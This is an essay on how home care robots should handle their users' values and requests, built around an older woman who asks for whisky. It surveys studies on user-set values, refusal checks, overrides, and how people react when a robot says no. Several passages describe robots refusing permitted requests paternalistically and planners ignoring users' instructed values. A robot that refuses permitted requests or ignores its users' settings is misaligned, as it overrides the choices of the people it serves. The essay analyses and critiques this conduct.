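The order in which people supply their norms can also be unfair. Liao and colleagues point out that if the norms of the maker and the law come first, a user could read them and write her own to get round them. In an ordinary home, the maker might well have the advantage instead, since it has lawyers to draft its norms and Emma does not.

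Probably few households could write such norms. Covering a single incident in the marijuana example took eight norms and a claim. The 2019 paper describes the form of the document in which users would set out their norms as an open problem. It also assumes that each party's values will stay the same for as long as the system lasts, which is unlikely for a teenager. The 2023 version suggests that an engineer could give people a table of situations and have them tick what the machine should do in each, but the table has to stay small.

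Alcaraz accepts that users may lack the time and expertise to specify their norms, and proposes extracting them from data on how users have behaved, since users tend to resemble one another. Emma would then not have to specify her own norms, but her stand-in might argue for what most people in the data would want. Most of the competition's entrants did not finish, even though they had chosen to spend time on the problem. Robohub does not explain why, and teams drop out of contests for many reasons.

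A family could probably manage something like the third stage of the 2023 design on its own by stating who decides what, rather than listing norms for every situation. For instance, Emma decides what she eats and drinks, her daughter decides who may enter the flat while Emma is in hospital, and in a medical emergency the robot calls an ambulance whatever anyone has told it. These three rules leave most situations uncovered, but Emma and her daughter could discuss them over lunch before the robot arrives.

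## Letting users set the robot's values

The three rules that Emma and her daughter might agree on don't cover most situations. The robot could fill the gaps by learning what Emma cares about and acting on that. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn calls such a care robot a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. If Emma ranks her independence above her health, her robot brings the whisky. If a neighbour who puts health first owned the same model, it might try to talk her out of the drink.

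### A robot that learns its user's morality

Misselhorn's avatar exists only as a design. Its designers begin with a list of values from the capability approach, Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's theory of what people need to flourish. The list includes life, bodily health and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. The designers then use interviews with people who need care to make the list more specific.

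The robot next asks its user to choose between options in everyday scenarios. For example, it asks how soon and how insistently it should step in if she has not moved for a while, and whether it should monitor her health constantly and report to a hospital. It uses her answers to infer how she ranks the values, then applies that ranking to new cases. It keeps revising the ranking as they live together, and she can override its decisions at any time.

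Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, an earlier design from 2005, also served one person, but it aimed only at that person's wellbeing. It would have tracked the user's pulse, blood pressure and other signs to find the action that did her the most good. Misselhorn objects that this leaves no room for other things the user may value, such as not being monitored all day.

The case for the avatar rests on autonomy and moral disagreement. Misselhorn draws on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that careful, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about ethics because the evidence is mixed, moral concepts are vague and people judge from different life experiences. If so, no expert has the authority to decide for Emma in matters that mainly affect her. That counts against the Andersons' robot, which takes its principle from ethicists. People also weigh health, privacy and independence differently at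 different stages of life, so a young engineer may guess badly what someone of 68 would want. Misselhorn adds that an avatar might protect a user's autonomy better than carers or relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own views.

The avatar would suit only people who are physically frail but can still make basic decisions about their lives. That probably includes Emma, but it excludes many people with dementia, who are the intended users of a good share of today's companion robots.

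A Kantian might object that a person who hands moral decisions to a machine gives up part of her autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only where the user cannot, and that the user exercises moral judgement in working through the scenarios. The reply works well for a forgotten tablet or a fall. It applies less to the whisky, because Emma is awake and asking for it, so the robot does not need a model of her values to find out what she wants. The avatar is most useful when the robot cannot ask her, or when asking every time would exasperate her.

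### Makers who decide on the user's behalf

When a patient cannot make her own medical decisions, another person may make them as her proxy. Millar (2014), in *Technology as moral proxy*, argues that a device similarly acts as a moral proxy for somebody when its design answers a moral question that comes up during use. Millar's 2015 version opposes the view that tools are morally neutral and only the people around them can be judged.

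When a manufacturer locks a ban on alcohol into a care robot, it decides for Emma whether she should drink. Millar regards this as paternalism when the question is personal. In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, Millar (2014) compares it to when doctors commonly made important treatment decisions for their patients and often deceived them about it. Doctors now need informed consent. Millar suggests that where deep moral commitments are at stake, the law could treat a manufacturer's failure to get the user's consent as a kind of product defect. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* similarly argues that hard moral cases require the user's input, although many ethical decisions in a machine are not hard in this sense.

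The comparison with medicine suits Emma, whose robot is partly a medical device. But a doctor can explain a decision to the patient in person, while a company that sells the same robot to thousands of people cannot talk to each of them and usually relies on a contract instead. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, notes that users often have little or no influence on the terms of such contracts, which often fail to produce meaningful consent. Having users accept a contract would therefore not answer Millar's complaint. Misselhorn's scenarios are closer to a consultation, though the company still chooses which scenarios to ask about.

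### The ethical knob

The most detailed proposal for a user setting comes from work on self-driving cars. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes an imagined dial that sets what the car does when it cannot avoid killing someone. At one end the car favours other people, at the other it favours the passenger, and in the middle it counts everyone equally.

The argument for letting passengers set a self-driving car's ethics is partly legal. A driver who saves her own life by hitting a pedestrian can often plead necessity. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier was in no danger and may not have that defence. If the passenger chooses the setting, the decision is made by the person whose life is at risk. She might still have to pay damages, and her insurer might charge more for a selfish setting.

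A real car would know only the chances of each outcome, so the dial gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life gets the rest. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person's death and takes the action with the lower result. Contissa and colleagues work through several cases with one passenger and one pedestrian:

| Passenger's weight | Chance passenger dies if car swerves | Chance pedestrian dies if it doesn't | Swerving | Going straight | The car |
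|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be, and they would also hold the manufacturer liable if its dial allowed an illegal choice.

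The same arithmetic could run a home robot. Suppose Emma has gone quiet in the bathroom, and the robot can go in or wait outside. There is a 90% chance that going in would intrude on her and a 20% chance that she is hurt. If she has set privacy at 0.3 and safety at 0.7, going in scores 0.27 and waiting scores 0.14. The robot picks the option with the lower score, so it waits. If the silence continues and the chance that she is hurt rises above about 39%, it goes in.

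If she had set privacy at 0.6, going in would score 0.54, and waiting could never score more than 0.40. The robot would stay outside even if it were certain that she was lying injured on the floor. Few people would expect a setting slightly above the middle to have that effect.

Virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or results, offers an alternative to a dial for adjusting a robot's character. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) use a method based on it to tune a robot in a simulated home for an elderly resident. They also ask ethicists to look for shortcomings in the robot's behavior. But they aim to fit the robot to the ethical needs of a place, which may differ from the wishes of the person living there.

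### What could go wrong

The bathroom example shows that users may be bad at predicting what a setting will do. In *Here's a terrible idea*, a 2014 reply to the idea of adjustable cars, Patrick Lin argues that a setting merely moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer. A resulting injury may even count as premeditated if the customer could foresee it. If Emma's robot left her on the floor, its maker could point out that she had chosen the setting.

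Misselhorn would have the robot learn from concrete cases, keep learning, and let its user correct it. This helps with mistakes that Emma notices and survives, but she cannot override a robot while she is unconscious. A maker could do more by spelling out the consequences whenever she changes a setting, such as "I will not come in, even if I think you have fallen." It could also leave that setting out. The older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups would probably have agreed with leaving it out, since they did not think Louis should be able to program his robot never to call for help.

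One objection is that some settings would harm other people. This objection is powerful for cars, because one person's setting endangers strangers. Contissa and colleagues report that Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller prefer a single compulsory setting for every car because they think personal settings would lead to results that society does not want. The objection has less force for home robots, because more of what they do affects mainly the user. Misselhorn excludes any wish to injure or offend people or animals, and a maker can prevent users from changing some safety limits.

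Someone still has to decide what counts as Emma's own business. Her daughter, who may have to pick her up off the kitchen floor after the third whisky, would not say that the drinking affects only Emma. Misselhorn's standard is whether a decision *primarily* affects the person receiving care. By that standard, Emma may choose to drink, but she may not have the robot pour whisky for her young grandson.

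Letting users set a robot's values is harder in homes with several users. Misselhorn suggests that each person in need of care might have their own robot, which would be expensive at NEO's price of $20,000. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that one robot negotiate between its users' profiles, within legal limits. In its example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy.

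Alice and Bob have each ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority people should get for various reasons. Alice gives 4 to having a small child, 3 to urgency and 2 to old age, so by her rankings, her small child and urgent need outweigh Bob's age by 7 to 2. Bob gives these considerations 5, 3 and 4, so Alice also wins by his rankings, 8 to 4. The robot carries on to the bathroom. To protect privacy, it weighs one additional fact about a user at a time and stops as soon as one user's rankings support the other's claim. A ranking applies to everybody, so Bob cannot raise the priority of old age only for himself. If the two sets of rankings never lead to the same result, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

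Reichert and colleagues ran 90 simulated conflicts between ten invented users, and the robot always reached the answer they had worked out by hand from the same profiles. This shows that the program works as they intended, but not that real people would accept its decisions. The program also decides only whose request comes first. Ranking old age against urgency can't resolve the disagreement between Emma and her daughter, which is about whether the robot should fetch the whisky at all.

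A user who depends on others may also not choose freely. Emma's daughter could sit beside her while she answers the scenarios, or refuse to help unless Emma gives the answers she wants. Just as car insurers might charge more for a selfish setting, a health insurer might charge less for a robot set to put health first. Misselhorn insists that nobody should be forced to use a care robot, and Emma can override hers if her daughter talked her into a setting she dislikes. But Emma must control the override herself, because if the account's administrator controls it, the avatar may end up acting on her daughter's values in Emma's name.

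### Whether the planner would obey

Letting users set a robot's values is of little use if the robot's planner doesn't follow the setting. Han and colleagues tested this with RobotValues, a collection of 8,707 household scenes in which a robot must choose what to do next. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor before someone slips, or it can try to comfort her.

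#### How the scenes were made

AI models produced almost everything in the collection. Without guidance, such models tend to write similar stories, so the researchers based each scene on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. One respondent was a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who worked part time and lived with her in-laws. They then added one of ten rooms and one of five times of day, and a language model wrote a situation in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do.

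Next, a model proposed 17 actions for each scene, starting from a different value each time. It also described how every person affected would react to each action. From those reactions, a model identified the value that the action served most, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Another model sorted these values into the ten norms from the American and Chinese survey. Finally, an image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.

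AI judges removed weak scenes and duplicate actions, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the pictures. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with 59,612 actions in total, or just under seven per scene.

#### What the models chose by default

The researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. They asked each model to pick the most appropriate action five times per scene, with the options in a different order each time. To find each model's default preferences, they treated every choice as a set of contests in which the chosen action beat each of the others. They gave each value a worth *w*, so that value *i* beats value *j* with probability *w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w<sub>i</sub>* + *w<sub>j</sub>*). For example, if safety had a worth of 3 and privacy a worth of 1, safety would beat privacy in three contests out of four.

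A simple count of choices would have favoured safety, because 27% of the actions served safety and only 8% served privacy. With the contest method, every value would get about the same worth if a model chose at random.

Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored consistently high. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low in many of the models. The test can't show that these preferences are wrong, since no scene has an official right answer. But a maker who built a robot on one of those models would be selling, perhaps unknowingly, a machine that tends to rank privacy near the bottom.

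#### What happened when the researchers set a value

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. Sometimes this was the value the model's default choice already served, and sometimes it was a different one. The table shows how often each model picked an action that served the requested value. In the last column, the instruction used the detailed description of the value instead of the name of a norm.

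| Model | Same as default | Different from default | Different, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% | 27.0% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% | 31.2% |
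| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% | 28.4% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Choosing at random | about 35% | about 20% | – |

When the requested value differed from the default, six of the ten models did worse than random choice. The default action is always wrong in these cases, and a random choice is not biased toward it. The first column shows that the models were also wrong between a fifth and a third of the time even when they only had to repeat what they had already chosen.

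The models often failed to follow the instruction even when they could identify which value an action served. When asked to name the value behind an action, models that answered correctly followed the instruction more often than the others, but still only 16% to 29% of the time when it went against their default. So a robot could identify that staying out of the bathroom protects Emma's privacy, have an instruction to put her privacy first, and still go in.

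Detailed instructions worked somewhat better for every model. This suggests that in a robot's settings menu, an instruction such as "don't come into the bathroom unless I call" would work better than a slider marked "privacy".

#### How far the result reaches

The scenes are invented, and AI models wrote the labels used to determine which answers count as correct. Two of the researchers checked the detailed value labels for about 100 scenes and agreed with nearly all of them. They agreed much less with the AI judge used to select which scenes were good enough to keep. Neither check shows that the woman in Libya would have described her values the same way.

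The multiple-choice format also excludes actions that try to satisfy every value at once, though people do this all the time. The researchers told the models that wrote the actions to leave these out. A person in that hallway might throw a towel over the puddle and then sit down with the woman who is crying. A robot that makes its own plans could do the same, but the test would not capture it.

The most important limitation is the choice of models. Most of the ten models have between two and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for 2026. The researchers left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT because they wanted models that roboticists use. They considered Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 but found that running it on more than 8,000 images would be too expensive and slow.

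Stronger models may well do better. In both model families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model followed conflicting instructions more often. Instructions can also change a model's verdicts a great deal, as when Sermanet and colleagues told one to treat good as bad. But that model was judging instructions, not choosing actions, so the result doesn't show how the best planners would treat Emma's settings. A maker would have to run a test like RobotValues on its own planner before promising her that a setting works.

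#### Training a model to follow the setting

To try to fix the problem, the researchers also trained the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, giving it the requested value and the matching action for each. They then tested it on scenes left out of the training. When the requested value went against the untrained model's default, the share of correct choices rose from 18% to 78%. Training can therefore reduce this weakness in small models.

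Some of that gain may come from the model learning how this collection labels its actions. On a separate test about choosing between written replies, the trained model improved only from 48% to 53.5%. It still went against the instruction in more than a fifth of the household cases, which would be a lot of mistakes for a robot that makes such choices every day.

Emma could not do this training. The robot's maker or the developer of its model would have to decide that users' settings should override the model's own preferences, and for which values. A planner trained this way would follow the setting whoever entered it, so Emma's daughter could use it to keep the whisky in the cupboard as easily as Emma could use it to get a drink.

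## When a robot refuses its user

If Emma's daughter sets the robot to leave the whisky in the cupboard, it will have to refuse when Emma asks for a drink. It is technically easy to build a robot that ignores every request, but much harder to build one that refuses the right requests, for reasons its user can understand and dispute. Roboticists call a deliberate refusal non-compliance, which distinguishes it from a breakdown.

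### Five checks before the robot agrees

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) list five conditions a request should meet before a robot accepts it. The right-hand column applies them to Emma's whisky.

| Check | Emma's whisky |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do this? | It has to know how to find a bottle and pour from it |
| 2. Capacity: is it physically able to? | A tabletop robot without arms fails here |
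| 3. Priority and timing: can it do this right now? | It may be charging, or helping someone who has fallen |
| 4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this? | It may have to obey Emma, or only her daughter |
| 5. Permissibility: would this break a rule or principle? | There may be a rule against harming people, or against serving alcohol |

If the request fails one of the first three checks, Emma doesn't get her drink, but the refusal isn't a judgement on her drinking. She might be annoyed that a robot without arms can't serve her, but she could hardly accuse it of controlling her life. Moral questions arise only at the last two checks, which depend on who may give the robot orders and whether a risk Emma takes with her own body counts as a harm it should prevent.

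Those two checks are still necessary. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe a robot that doesn't understand social roles and follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to. When a contractor asks for one more plank, it rips a board off the neighbour's fence. In a less clear-cut example, a care home resident asks a robot to come and help in her room, and it goes, although it was supposed to stay in the common area. They count this as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on how the home defined the robot's role, and the resident probably had no part in that.

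Briggs and Scheutz programmed a simple version of the checks into a Nao robot. The central rule is

obl(φ) ∧ ¬per(¬φ) ⇒ goal(φ)

The robot adopts a goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. A supervisor's ordinary requests create obligations, but only an administrator can order certain reserved actions. If Emma's daughter were the administrator and had made serving alcohol a reserved action, Emma's request for it would fail at the fourth check, before the robot considered her health.

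In the demonstration, the fifth check used a single principle, which let the robot decline anything that could harm anyone, including itself. Under that principle, the robot could refuse to bring whisky, but it could also refuse to bring a kitchen knife or help someone climb the stairs. A home robot would need a much narrower rule, and somebody would have to decide how much harm to allow.

In the demonstration, a person told the Nao, standing at the edge of a surface, to walk forward. It refused because its sensors detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and with this new information, the robot obeyed the next command.

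However, the robot took the person's word for it. Emma could also tell her robot that the doctor now allows her one glass. If the robot always accepted what she said, the check would achieve little, but if it demanded proof, it would treat a grown woman as a suspect.

### Which refusals a user may override

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss what should happen after a robot refuses a request. They work through ten imagined refusals by guide dogs, taxis, nurses and household assistants, including a household assistant that will not bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. They argue that a robot should always give reasons for a refusal, and that people should have the final say in at least some cases.

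How a robot should explain a refusal depends on the kind of refusal. A robot that tried and failed should say what it attempted and what happened. If it refuses on safety grounds, it should give a safety analysis. If it refuses because of a norm, it should name the norm and explain why the norm exists. Emma's robot would therefore have to tell her that her doctor advised her to give up drinking, and why, rather than only that alcohol is unavailable. She could then reply that she has heard all this and wants the drink anyway.

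To override a refusal, the user has to show that she has the authority and accept liability. If the refusal is based on a norm, she also has to go through a dialogue with the robot. The middle column below gives the paper's verdicts, and the examples apply them to Emma's flat.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | There is no whisky in the flat |
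| It is unsafe for the user | Yes | The whisky would damage Emma's liver |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | Emma wants a pan of hot oil carried past her grandson |
| It is unsafe for the robot | In an emergency | Emma has fallen on a wet floor that could ruin its motors |
| It is unethical or antisocial | Yes | Emma wants loud music at midnight |
| It is illegal | Yes | Emma wants the parcel outside her neighbour's door |
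| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Emma wants the robot to stop cleaning and come to her |

By these verdicts, the robot should give Emma her whisky. Slavkovik and colleagues also rank six of their ten refusals by how acceptable it would be for a person to disagree with the robot. The refusal to give an alcoholic a beer is the second most acceptable to disagree with, after a cleaning robot's refusal to mop up a spill because another robot has that job.

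#### Harm to the user

Elsewhere in the paper, Slavkovik and colleagues write that the user should have no choice when complying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or someone else. Their example is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross the road while a driver is running a red light. This conflicts with the verdict that users may override refusals made for their own safety.

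One way to reconcile the two positions is to ask whether the user knows about the danger. The guide dog's owner doesn't know about the car. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. On that view, the robot may hold back until its user knows the danger, and the choice is then hers. Slavkovik and colleagues do not draw this distinction, but it would explain why Emma should win the argument about her liver and why the guide dog's owner should not be able to order the dog into traffic. Distinguishing immediate from gradual harm would also separate the two cases, since a car can kill within seconds while whisky takes years to destroy a liver, but it would leave a competent adult unable to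 insist on anything with an immediate risk, such as climbing a ladder.

#### Illegal requests

Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They conclude that a user may make a robot break the law if she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. This is sensible for one of their examples, a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. It works badly for another, an assistant that refuses on ethical grounds to send phishing emails, because their conclusions would let a user override that refusal too. Yet they rule out overrides that endanger bystanders because bystanders cannot consent to the risk, and the recipients of phishing emails have not consented either. It would be more consistent to ask who bears the harm than whether the robot's objection is about safety, ethics or law.

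The user's acceptance of liability does not help the neighbour whose parcel was stolen, and it might not clear the manufacturer. Contissa and colleagues would also hold a car's manufacturer liable for offering an illegal setting. Oddly, the verdicts would let Emma have the robot steal a parcel at any time, after some discussion, but interrupt its cleaning only in an emergency.

#### Dementia and addiction

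Suppose a man with dementia tells his robot to unlock the front door at three o'clock on a winter night. The robot refuses for his safety, and he overrides it. Slavkovik and colleagues make understanding a condition only for overriding norms, but accepting liability means little if he doesn't know that it is night or that it is freezing outside. It would therefore be a mistake to let him override the robot here. But he should not be denied every override, because dementia affects some abilities before others, and he may be quite capable of deciding to skip his exercises or have a second pudding. The requirement that a user show authority could help, since a carer could hold authority over the front door while the man kept it over what he eats. The paper does not discuss who should hold it.

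Emma's case is different because she understands the risk. If understanding is enough, she is entitled to override the refusal every evening. But with addiction, she may ask at eleven at night for a drink she had hoped at breakfast not to want. Emma can tell which of these wishes is really hers, but her daughter and the robot cannot. She could tell the robot in the morning to refuse her after the second glass, and its refusal that night would then enforce her own decision.

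Emma should get medical advice before asking the robot to refuse her alcohol altogether. People who are physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so a robot that cut off her only supply to protect her could put her in hospital.

#### When the robot should consider refusing

Examining every request in this way would be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three shortcuts. The robot could refuse everything on a fixed list of tasks, situations or people, much as Tuttösí and colleagues' fetching robot withholds certain objects during a cool-down period. It could run its checks only when something triggers them, such as a low battery or a possible conflict with a norm. Or it could check requests at random and learn which users and tasks tend to give grounds for refusal. In a flat where only Emma asks for alcohol, a robot that learned this way might start to question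 all her requests, including one for a glass of water.

### How people react to a refusal

#### The disobedience benchmark

For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which software learns when to refuse. A simulated person gives a series of commands. For each one, the software receives an imprecise estimate of the risk, along with the person's mood and level of trust. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose something safer, or refuse in one of four ways: flatly, with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern, or with a suggested alternative.

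Software that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky commands. A simple rule that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed level reduced this to 25.8%. Four programs trained by trial and error kept it below 2% with the kinds of people they had trained on. With unfamiliar people and added disturbances, such as noisier risk estimates, harm rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%, and refusals rose from roughly 14 to 17 per session to between 26 and 31. A household that behaves unlike the training examples could therefore get a robot that is less safe and refuses more often.

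One program was blocked from complying when the risk appeared high. According to the paper's abstract, the block eliminated unsafe compliance, but the program still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands with familiar people and 8.3% under the harder conditions. When Kuzmenko and Shvai took a program without the block and removed its options to ask for clarification and propose alternatives, its score for refusing at the right times fell from 0.81 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. This hurt performance more than any other change they tried, which suggests that a robot that can only comply or refuse will often make the wrong choice.

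They also asked 54 people, mostly in Ukraine and with an average age of 22, to read about ten risky requests in places such as hospitals and warehouses. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. Each participant saw one of three responses to each request, chosen at random, and rated it on several scales from 1 to 7:

| Response | Example | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|
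| Complies | Lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | Says it is worried that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | Offers to fetch a dolly to move the crate | 6.20 |

Participants rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic. But the two styles differ by less than a tenth of a point on trust, and nobody rated a plain refusal. The ratings therefore show that people trust a robot more when it refuses a dangerous order, but not that a kind manner adds to that trust. The simulation cannot show this either, because its trust formula, which the researchers based on these ratings, adds trust whenever the robot explains a refusal.

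The constructive refusal would also be harder to use with Emma. With the dolly, the supervisor still gets the crate moved, but a robot that offered Emma apple juice would be refusing what she wanted and proposing something else.

#### Matching the tone to the request

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), 58 Americans watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a young child, teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replies either with a mild question, such as whether the student should be asking this, or with a rebuke that the request is wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

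The researchers report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, where 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Participants thought the rebuke was far too harsh for the student who wanted a hint (about 89,000), and they liked the robot less afterwards (96). There was weak evidence that the mild question was too gentle for the wallet request (2.7), and the question did not make the robot noticeably less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the harshness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, and that a robot that is unsure should choose the gentler reply.

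Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, put 31 people from a university in a room with a physical robot, a Furhat, which has an expressive face. Each participant played a member of a team whose colleague had stepped out, and made 16 improper requests, such as asking for the colleague's payment code or for help with a prank. The robot answered in four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7:

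| Style of refusal | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt ("No, that is absolutely wrong") | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Formal and apologetic, citing a duty | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Familiar and teasing | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Vague ("What a thing to say") | 3.65 | 4.62 |

People evidently did not want a robot to hint or to act like an old friend. Overall, they also rated the blunt reply closest to the right level of harshness. The pairing of reply and request made no difference to that rating. This does not fit well with the Battleship result, but Mott and colleagues suggest that their requests may have been too similar in seriousness to show a difference.

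In both experiments, the person making the request was trying to cheat, snoop on or make fun of someone else, but Emma is asking for a drink in her own home. If her robot gave even the mildest reply from the Battleship study, asking whether she *should* be making the request, it would imply that she had done something wrong.

#### Questions that suggest consent

A robot can also give the wrong impression before it refuses. Many robots ask for clarification of an ambiguous instruction before checking whether they would carry it out. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 Americans a video of Pepper in a laboratory with two computers. Half saw a man ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw him ask it to knock the computer over. In both versions, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the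 right.

Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, both before and after the request. Ratings rose more among those who had heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over. The difference was large, at about 1.03 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). Their estimates of what the robot considered permissible shifted by about the same amount.

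Jackson and Williams acknowledge that their design does not show that Pepper's question caused the change, because only that group had heard a man calmly ask a robot to destroy equipment. A version in which Pepper refused outright would have helped to separate the effect of the question from that of the man's request. The experiment also measured opinions just after a short video, so it does not show whether months with such a robot would change how anyone behaves.

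The remedy in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) is reasonable either way. The robot checks every possible meaning of an ambiguous request against its moral rules before it replies. If Emma's robot is going to refuse her both the whisky and the brandy, it should not first ask which one she wants.

#### Reasons, control and giving up

A robot sometimes has more than one reason to refuse an order. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, a 2025 study by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, used videos in which a person ordered a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman called Gabbie. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee, so the orders varied in how wrong they were and how hard they were to carry out. The replies participants chose suggested that the robot should always mention the moral reason and, in some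 situations, add the physical one.

Under the verdicts of Slavkovik and colleagues, Emma can override a robot's moral objection but not its inability to do something. If the maker had blocked alcohol but the robot told her it couldn't reach the cupboard, she would lose her chance to object.

A robot's explanations may build less trust than researchers hope. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict with it, but its explanations made no significant difference. If Emma's robot explained its refusals well but she could not override them, she might trust it no more than if it gave no explanation.

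A robot's protests can have a large effect on its user even if it eventually obeys. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a physical Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just finished building. The robot protested about the red tower and showed signs of distress if they persisted, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the results concern people's reactions and not the robot's judgement.

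The respondent to the Robohub poll who wanted a care robot to refuse once or twice and then obey may have thought this left the decision to the patient. The soda can case suggests that many patients would give up before the robot obeyed. They might give up because they had reconsidered, or because they were tired or felt sorry for the robot. Whether a robot should affect people in that way is a question about persuasion.

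### When a refusal is paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice about her own life for her own good. Many of the refusals a home robot needs to make are not paternalistic, because they protect someone other than the user. Emma, for example, has no claim to override a robot that refuses to pour whisky for her young grandson or carry hot oil past him.

When the drink is for Emma, the robot's reason for refusing determines whether the refusal is paternalistic. If she doesn't know that her new tablet reacts badly with alcohol, the robot should not serve her until it has warned her, just as Mill would stop the man at the bridge. If she told it that morning to stop her after two glasses, it is following her instructions. But if she knows what her doctor advised and has decided to drink anyway, a robot that still refuses is enforcing someone else's opinion of how she should live.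 That refusal is just as paternalistic when the robot sounds apologetic, though the tone makes it more pleasant for her.

A human carer might refuse to pour the drink because she doesn't want to help Emma harm herself, and most people would respect that. Slavkovik and colleagues use the term "conscientious objection" for a robot's refusal to do something immoral, but today's robots have no conscience. The objection belongs to the maker, the daughter or whoever else set the rule. They may have good reasons, and a company may reasonably not want its product to serve alcohol to an alcoholic. But the company should tell buyers and users in advance that the robot will refuse, and the robot should tell Emma whose rule it is so that she can raise it with them.

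Emma can't reach the cupboard without the robot, so if it refuses to help, it also keeps her from having what is inside. A robot needs stronger reasons to refuse a user who relies on it more, but the families and doctors of these users are also the most likely to want it to refuse.

Paternalism can be justified when someone cannot make a particular decision, as with the man who wants to go out into the freezing night. A person who knows him should judge whether he can decide this for himself, limit that judgement to the front door, and review it as his condition changes. The robot should also wake somebody, because the man may have a reason for going out that a locked door doesn't address.

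## What a home robot may see, keep secret and report

When a man with dementia tries to go out at three in the morning and his robot wakes a relative, it also tells the relative what he was doing. The robot has to watch the door to do this, so it will see plenty of other things too. The table shows what happens to one fact, that Emma drank three whiskies last night, in a robot like hers.

| Step | Who sets the rule | Whose expectation it may breach |
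|---|---|---|
| The camera sees her drinking | The maker, and the account holder if some rooms can be off limits | Emma's, if she thinks the robot watches only while it works |
| The robot stores what it saw | The maker | Emma's, if she thinks it forgets |
| A remote worker sees the bottle | The maker's contract and the account holder's settings | Emma's and any visitor's, since neither may have signed anything |
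| Her daughter asks how much she drank | The maker's permissions and the account holder | Emma's |
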